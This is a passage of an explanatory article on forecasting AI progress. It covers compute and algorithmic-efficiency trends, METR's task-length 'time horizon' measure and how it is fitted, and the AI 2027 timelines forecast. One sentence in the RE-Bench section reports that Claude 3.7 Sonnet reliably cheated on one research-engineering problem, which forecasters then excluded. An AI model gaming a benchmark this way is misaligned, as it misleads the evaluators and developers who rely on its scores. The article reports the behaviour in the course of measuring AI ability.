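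As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and applied fourfold annual growth. This gives 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The check is partly circular, because the growth rate comes from data that include both models. Using only data from before GPT-3, a forecaster would have chosen an annual rate between threefold and sevenfold. Those rates give between 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a tenfold range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

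The trend has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4.

Some sources of this growth cannot last. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth rate.

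### How fast algorithms improve

Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms came from image recognition, where efficiency had improved by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and from newer work on language. In that work, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text. They started from the DeepMind scaling law that the Direct Approach also used, and changed it so that each parameter and each token of data counts for more every year:

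L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b describe how quickly algorithms make better use of parameters (N) and data (D). In most versions the researchers left out the constant E because they could not estimate it from their data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the efficiency gains for parameters and data together give the gain for compute. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the model and compared how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it.

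"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore grows 2.7-fold a year, or 1.7 OOMs over four years (95% interval 1.0 to 3.2), which closely matches Aschenbrenner's range of one to three.

The match is weaker support than it looks. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Developers tended to introduce better algorithms and bigger models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also attributed 60–95% of the performance improvement to greater scale, whereas Aschenbrenner called algorithms a "similarly important" driver. Part of the difference is that they counted only pre-training, the first and usually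 largest stage of training, and left out most of what he called unhobbling.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They could explain most of the historical gain only by also counting two changes that help more as models grow: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and training on more data per parameter.

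These two changes made up 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team's largest model had only 29 million parameters, so its figures for bigger models are extrapolations.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rows for compute and algorithms in Aschenbrenner's table are not independent. Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress would be the growing benefit of old ideas in larger models, so slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Two changes produced most of the gain, and nothing guarantees another advance as large as the transformer by 2027. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward.

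Later estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running open models at a fixed benchmark score and adjusts for falling hardware prices. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds model size and the amount of data fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run so far to reach a given score on a capabilities index.

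| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | OOMs in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a fixed loss on text | 2.7-fold | 1.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3-fold | 1.9 |
| MIRI | Least training compute to reach a known capability score | 16- to 60-fold | 4.8–7.1 |

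MIRI's figure is so high partly because capability scores include gains from later training, and partly because it reflects how little compute developers need to match what others have already done. A company training the world's most capable model cannot count on the same savings. The two middle rows are a better guide for such a company, and they support Aschenbrenner's best guess of about two OOMs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

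### From compute to ability

Even if every rate is right, the forecast is sound only if equal steps in OOMs produce equal steps in ability, and the scaling laws do not establish that they do. With the exponent from the Direct Approach, five OOMs of compute cut a model's remaining error about 5.6-fold. Another five OOMs cut it by the same factor, but the absolute reduction is less than a fifth of the first. The second step therefore adds as much ability as the first if ability depends on the factor by which error falls, but much less if it depends on the absolute reduction.

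Aschenbrenner replied in a footnote that scores on practical tests also improve predictably with compute. OpenAI had found a consistent trend on coding problems across a million-fold range of compute when it plotted the results on the right scale. This is good evidence against the view that scale improves only text prediction, but nobody knows what score on such a chart corresponds to a competent AI researcher.

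Aschenbrenner used school ages in place of that missing number, but they are no easier to agree on than the scales Cotra had rejected in 2020. Ages rank the models without showing how far apart they are. The gap between a high-school student and a researcher could be much larger than the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student. Aschenbrenner called the comparison "highly imperfect" and acknowledged that GPT-4's abilities were uneven. Much of his evidence for its level came from exam results. A student who does well in exams can usually also remember last week's work and learn a new job, but GPT-4 could do neither.

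His strongest reply was that people who bet against the trend had usually been wrong. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%. Professional forecasters expected slow progress, but models reached 50% within about a year and over 90% by 2024. This is good evidence that people underestimate AI progress on tests, but weaker evidence that they underestimate its progress on jobs, because a maths problem has one right answer and requires no knowledge of a particular workplace.

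Aschenbrenner also saw a risk that developers would run out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web contained about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text in training stops helping after about 16 passes. He guessed that developers would find a way around the shortage, for example by having models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes, but he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

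With error bars this wide, his arithmetic supports his more careful claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", but not his statement near the end of the chapter that "we are on course for AGI by 2027".

### The forecast against events

The hardware arrived about when Aschenbrenner predicted. In a later chapter, he expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to be equivalent to about a million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

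Training compute for the best models grew more slowly than he expected. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of half an OOM a year would have meant about 18 times as much. Each full generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on that path. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, the model before it, but still did better on many useful tasks.

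Unhobbling produced a large gain around September 2024, when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, this let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. As an illustration, developers who once had to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. The saving varies between benchmarks, so counting it as one OOM is only approximate.

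Aschenbrenner had listed the inability to think before answering as one of the main limits on models, and developers fixed it within months. But he did not assign it a value in his total, and someone who counted only the orders of magnitude in leading models would have greatly underestimated progress by 2025. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without such training, even though the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

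Compute still mattered after the arrival of reasoning training. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that developers could quickly increase the compute used for reasoning training because it had started as a tiny share of total training compute. One estimate had it growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, reasoning training would take up most of the compute budget in not much more than a year, and further gains would again require larger training runs.

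Two reviews in 2026 graded the essay's predictions. Both relied heavily on AI for the analysis or the writing, so they are more useful for the evidence they collect than for their conclusions. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) concluded in March that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of his forecast and that benchmark scores were about where he expected. AI revenue was behind, at an annual rate of at most $60 billion, compared with the $100 billion he had predicted by mid-2026. AI agents could use tools but were not yet the "drop-in" colleagues he had described for 2027.

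In June, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) counted three predictions as on track and one, that open models would fall far behind, as clearly wrong. It left open whether AGI would arrive by 2027. The March review also left this open, but said the date had looked implausible six months earlier and had become more credible, mainly because AI had improved so much at software engineering.

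## March 2025: measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes

Cotra and Aschenbrenner both lacked an agreed scale for AI's abilities. In March 2025 the testing organisation METR published a chart that used human working time as the scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025. They estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time and called this its 50% time horizon. Among the best models, this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

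In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein, a co-author of the paper, told Daniel Filan why a new measure was needed. The tasks in an ordinary benchmark are all about equally difficult, so within a few years models go from failing most of them to passing most of them. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, and forecasters have to estimate informally how much harder it is. Any task can be measured by how long it takes a human, so a multiple-choice question and a day of engineering can go on the same scale.

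### The timed tasks

METR already had two sets of tasks with human completion times, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven problems in machine-learning research, and an expert gets eight hours for each. In one, the expert receives a language model with scrambled internal representations of words and must restore as much of its performance as possible.

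Both sets were too hard for older models, and GPT-3 failed every task in them. So the team wrote 66 tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. They wrote these before seeing how any AI model performed on them, to avoid favouring tasks that would produce a neat trend. The short tasks let them extend the chart back to GPT-2.

| Human time | Task | Comparable to |
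|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | A single step of a programmer's work |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | A small component of paid work |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | The easiest meaningful step in a software project |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | The smallest project worth paying for on its own |
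| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster with custom graphics-chip code | A valuable software project |

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the longer tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks on a web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The data include more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human result.

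The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 240, or about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and one slow worker can dominate an ordinary average. RE-Bench tasks instead all count as eight hours long, and an AI agent passes one if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

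Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take people. Rein told Filan that a success proves somebody can do the task in that time, while a failure may only mean that the person had never used a particular tool, got bored, or quit to earn a bonus on an easier task. Leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people often failed at them more than half the time.

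Filan also objected that solving a simple differential equation takes people who know how about as long as multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, yet far fewer people can do it. Rein replied that METR wanted to leave expertise out of the measure. Other benchmarks already test it, and models that can solve olympiad mathematics problems still fail at ordinary errands. He thought human time might more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires, and so a model's ability to act on its own, but he called this an open question.

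### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human level, so partial progress usually counted as failure. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the paper, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Counting partial scores would have raised that to nearly two hours.

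They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit estimates h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from one hour to two.

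Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 runs on 15-minute tasks and 2 of 10 runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Under the formula, the odds equal (h / t)^β. The human time rises 16-fold and the odds fall 16-fold, so β is 1. Since the odds are 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, h is 4 × 15, or 60 minutes.

Real results never lie exactly on a curve, so the fit chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. In the example, an h of two hours with the same β would predict success on 89% of the short runs and 33% of the long ones. The observed results would be less than half as probable as they are with an h of one hour. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as a sum over tasks:

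Σ w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

S is the agent's success rate on a task, and w is the task's weight. A task in a family of n similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, has a weight of 1/√n, so four crossword tasks together count as two. METR's original code also included a term that slightly flattened the curves. METR removed that term in 2026.

Once h and β are known, the horizon for any success rate follows:

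horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 15 minutes in the example. If β were 2, it would be half, or 30 minutes.

The example closely matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. A curve with these values predicts about 94% success on four-minute tasks, 20% on four-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks. The raw success rates fell somewhat more steeply as tasks got longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks above about four hours. One reason is that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole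 curve.

Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. The theory normally estimates each question's difficulty from people's answers. METR instead used the time humans take to complete a task as its difficulty, so a model's horizon does not depend on how other models performed and is measured in minutes rather than on an abstract scale.

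### Results from 2019 to 2025

In 2023, Richard Ngo and Steven Byrnes disagreed about whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On METR's tasks they are, and the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. Other features of a task also matter, since models tended to do better or worse than length predicted on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40. Nearly all the tasks involve computing, so the result does not settle Byrnes's doubt about inventing a new laser sensor.

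| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Success on HCAST | Success on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-4, updated | November 2023 | 9 minutes | 30% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 38% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 58% | 4% |
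| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | 65% | 40% |

The paper's abstract gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as "around 50 minutes", and the detailed results give 59 minutes. OpenAI's o3 appears only in a later version of the paper. o3 was slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HCAST and ten times as likely to succeed on RE-Bench, so the handful of eight-hour tasks in RE-Bench strongly influenced its score.

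Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope corresponds to the horizon doubling every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Adding o3 shortens the doubling time to 207 days. The 80% horizons are four to five times shorter, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

The two ends of the chart give a rough check on this. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 2,202 days later, had a horizon 1,770 times as long. That is 10.8 doublings, or one every 204 days.

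The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts the typical error at a factor of about two in either direction. But a sample with easier tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so most of these errors do not change the trend's slope. METR adds that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. In the calculation above, those values give doubling times of 172 and 216 days.

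Only the short tasks produced scores for the oldest models, so they could have created a false trend. To check, the team fitted a line to models from 2023 onwards using only HCAST and RE-Bench. The horizon doubled every 191 days, and when they extended the line backwards, it came close to the older models' scores on the short tasks.

The team also read through failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, while 2 of o1's 32 failures did. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's, although o1 failed at harder tasks.

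### The shape of the curve

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting linear growth, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every year, and hyperbolic growth, in which it becomes infinite on a particular date. Both fitted badly, while the exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation.

A straight line, an exponential curve and the simplest hyperbola, each drawn through the scores of GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give very different values for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. The straight line gives 40 minutes, the hyperbola about six seconds, and the exponential curve five minutes, which is about what GPT-4 achieved.

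This is strong evidence against the two alternatives METR tested, but other curves could fit just as well. An S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to level off, so the data cannot show whether growth is about to slow. Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter, can also look exponential for years. A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four differently shaped curves fit the data equally well and lead to very different forecasts.

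Kwa and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth eventually. An artificial general intelligence that could complete any task human experts can, however long, at least half the time would have an infinite 50% horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to steepen before anyone built such a system. The argument doesn't show when that would happen, and the trend could stay exponential for many years first.

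The 2025 data already showed signs of a faster pace. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 104 days. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon grew sixfold in 300 days, which is a doubling every 116 days. In one year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four.

West drew the first version of the chart in December 2024, using only that year's models, and it showed a doubling time of about four months. The team later added older models and got the seven-month figure. In the AXRP interview in September 2025, Rein said the four-month trend had predicted the newest models much better. His best guess was that growth was still exponential but at this faster pace. He had very little confidence in that guess, and called fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy".

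Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth had sped up because developers had begun to train models by rewarding them for completing whole tasks. This change could keep growth fast or could be a one-time gain. Which of the two rates forecasters use matters greatly, since METR's extrapolation to month-long software tasks already ranged from late 2028 to early 2031.

### What the number does not mean

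The hour in a one-hour time horizon is how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new measurements, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up. More than 80% of the successful runs in the 2025 paper also cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

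A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. With a horizon of 39 minutes, o1 completed some tasks that take people more than four hours and failed at some much shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point wrongly describes the horizon as the "longest task that the model can complete", although the same page later explains the method correctly.

A model with a 50% success rate gets the same result every time on some tasks and mixed results on others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again therefore helps with only some tasks.

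A manager cannot hand over every job shorter than the horizon, because about half the attempts near that length fail and somebody has to find out which. METR points out in its note that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work an AI can take over. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

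METR's human times also describe people who are new to a project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need far less time. The results apply to software and closely related work, and horizons in other fields can be very different. The team added "Software" to the paper's title for publication at the NeurIPS conference, making it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

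METR counts a task as long only if it cannot easily be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Comparing a model's horizon with a working day is also misleading. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, who could earn money for up to eight hours on a task, and found a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, shorter than o3's. They considered the human figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on.

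The 80% horizon is closer to what an employer would want to know, but it is less certain. Both the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. If a model improves on tasks it usually fails, the curve can flatten, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on easy tasks.

Later analyses disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short or too long. METR's post on modelling choices found that reasonable alternative curves would as much as double them for recent models. The reanalysis of METR's data concluded that they are about ten times too long, because METR's method does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An 80% horizon is therefore an uncertain measure of how long a task AI can complete dependably.

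Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

The horizon length, H, in Cotra's 2020 report also ranges from seconds to years, but it describes how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback.

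| | Cotra's horizon length | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | How a model learns | What a finished agent can do |
| Whose time it counts | The model's own experience during training | A skilled person's working time |
| Where the value comes from | Assumption, between one second and several years | Measurement on timed tasks |
| What a larger value means | Training costs more, so transformative AI arrives later | AI can do more, so transformative AI may be closer |

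As the last row shows, confusing the two meanings of "horizon" is a serious mistake, because a longer horizon implies slower AI progress in Cotra's model but more capable AI in METR's measurements.

Cotra's horizon length and METR's measure are easy to confuse because both concern how AI copes with long tasks. METR's announcement cites Cotra's report and Ngo's "t-AGI" as earlier work on the same idea. Kwa and colleagues describe her horizon as belonging to the "tasks required for AI to have transformative impacts", which sounds much like their own measure. Cotra also used human time as a guide, as in her video-game example. In a footnote, she noted that most of what GPT-3 could do would take a person less than a minute, which she thought consistent with a short horizon length.

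But a model can learn to do long tasks from short ones. Cotra gave the example of a system that answers customer-service calls. A call lasts several minutes, but much of the training teaches the model to produce sensible English, and one word is enough to show whether it is doing that well. The horizon length could therefore be much shorter than the call.

She also described an agent that has to learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. Learning to walk takes many parameters, N, and gives feedback at every step. Learning which way to go takes few parameters, M, but gives feedback only at the end. She suggested that the effective horizon length might be:

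(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If walking takes 1,000 times as many parameters as choosing a direction, the result is about 11 steps. The finished agent can pursue a goal for 10,000 steps, but training it takes about 11 times as much compute as it would with feedback after every step. Cotra was unsure how well this simple case represented real training.

If skills learned on short tasks did not carry over to long ones, developers would have to train models on tasks as long as the ones they wanted the models to do, and the two horizons would be closely linked. Training compute is proportional to H in Cotra's formula, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones, which METR counts as 167 working hours, would take 167 times as much compute for a model of the same size trained on the same number of examples.

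METR did not measure how developers trained the models, but its results give some evidence against such a strict link. Kwa and colleagues estimated that training compute had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, while the time horizon had grown 1,770-fold. If H had grown as fast as the time horizon, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would have left less than a sixfold increase for bigger models and more data, but GPT-3 alone was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Better algorithms could explain part of the gap, but more likely, much of what models learned from short feedback carried over to longer tasks. GPT-4, for instance, had learned mainly by predicting text, and it could do five-minute programming tasks.

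Training that rewards a model only when it completes a task brings the two horizons closer together again. A model trained this way on one-hour tasks may have to do work that would take a person an hour before it learns whether it succeeded. If progress on month-long tasks comes to depend on this training, each attempt will require a month's worth of such work, and the amount of training compute that Cotra feared in 2020 could still slow the trend.

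## 2025: turning the task-length trend into a date

METR's trend line shows how fast the time horizon has grown. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to choose a starting value, a doubling time, the horizon the milestone requires and the success rate at which to measure it, then adjust for whatever METR's tasks leave out. METR's data help with the starting value and the doubling time. The required horizon and the adjustment are largely guesses, and much of the disagreement among forecasters in 2025 was about them.

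METR chose the simplest milestone, a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, quotes METR's two reasons for the choice. The first is that Ngo's 2023 scheme places large software applications and scientific discoveries at that length. The second is that new employees take about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the background to a job as a person does.

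The number of doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rounded 50 minutes in February 2025 to a working month is:

doublings = log₂(167 × 60 / 50) ≈ 7.6

If each doubling takes seven months, as in the trend since 2019, they take 54 months in all and end in August 2029. If each takes four months, as in the trend since 2024, they take 31 months and end in September 2027. Other choices make the date later:

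| Change to the example | Extra doublings | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from 25 minutes instead of 50 | 1 | 7 months | 4 months |
| Require 80% success, starting from 15 minutes | 1.7 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Require a working year (2,000 hours) | 3.6 | 25 months | 14 months |
| Require ten working years | 6.9 | 48 months | 28 months |

METR's typical measurement error, a factor of two, matters much less than the choice of doubling time, which moves the date by almost two years. The required horizon can matter even more, and nobody knows what it is. The AI Futures Project argues that people have no comparable limit on the length of tasks they can do. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building Facebook, but he did it in stages, using skills such as programming, hiring and changing plans when something failed. An AI that had learned to plan,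 keep track of its work and recover from mistakes might need few new skills to go from a one-year project to a ten-year one. This makes any fixed threshold somewhat arbitrary, and it is the group's main reason for expecting later doublings to come faster.

### Extending the time horizon

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The calculations behind the March date are in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), by Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR. The supplement estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has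 human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition does not require the agent to decide which experiments are worth running.

Their first method extends METR's trend, using the 80% horizon.

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | None |
| Required horizon, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Required horizon, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
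| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

All the horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Lifland's ten-year horizon is surprisingly long for a coder only somewhat better than the best people because he scaled it up from six months. He thought an AI able to do six-month tasks, as timed by top engineers, could probably automate large coding projects. He then multiplied the six months by 20 because METR's tasks are easier than real work in some ways, and because the people METR timed were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. On real problems in METR's own software, such newcomers had taken 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. Jurkovic made no such adjustment. He noted that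 the people in METR's study had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake human coders well before reaching a ten-year horizon.

Lifland and Jurkovic also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, while Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for n doublings is then:

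months = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

T is the length of the first doubling, here 4.5 months, and α is the reduction at each step, here 0.1. With the median inputs, the two curves give very different waiting times:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
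| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's twentyfold allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work adds 19 months to the forecast on the exponential curve but less than five on the superexponential curve, so the choice of curve also determines how much the tests' shortcomings matter.

These waiting times leave out AI's contribution to AI research, which the forecast adds in every case, including the "exponential" one. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power. With Lifland's figure, overall progress when the superhuman coder arrives would be (8.5 + 1) / 2, or nearly five times as fast as in 2024. Progress speeds up toward that rate as the superhuman coder gets closer,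 so much of the remaining work takes less calendar time. In the simulations, which draw each uncertain input from its range thousands of times, the median date was 2027 for both men.

### Benchmarks and gaps

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, and considered what an AI that had mastered it would still be unable to do. They used five of the seven problems, dropping one because a model could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, which they thought the best human expert would reach in eight hours. The median person scored 0.66 in that time, and the best AI scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the highest score.

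An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland's 80% range for saturation was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. Each forecaster then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to get from saturation to a superhuman coder. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated this.

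| Gap still to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Sufficient speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
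| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland put more weight on this method than on the first because it lists what METR's tasks omit, instead of accounting for the omissions only through a very long required horizon. The forecasters had trends for the time horizon and the falling price of AI, but they had little evidence for most of the rows and estimated those much less rigorously.

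The row for vague goals shows how much the numbers depended on judgement. RE-Bench lets agents check their scores at any time, and they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. Jurkovic found that AI's results on METR's less tidy tasks lagged behind its results on tidier ones by 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer tasks. His median estimate for the vague-goals gap was nevertheless three months, partly because he expected an AI that could handle very long projects to have already crossed about half of it. FutureSearch estimated 18 months, arguing that an AI without ready-made feedback would have to understand the shifting aims of dozens of people in an organisation.

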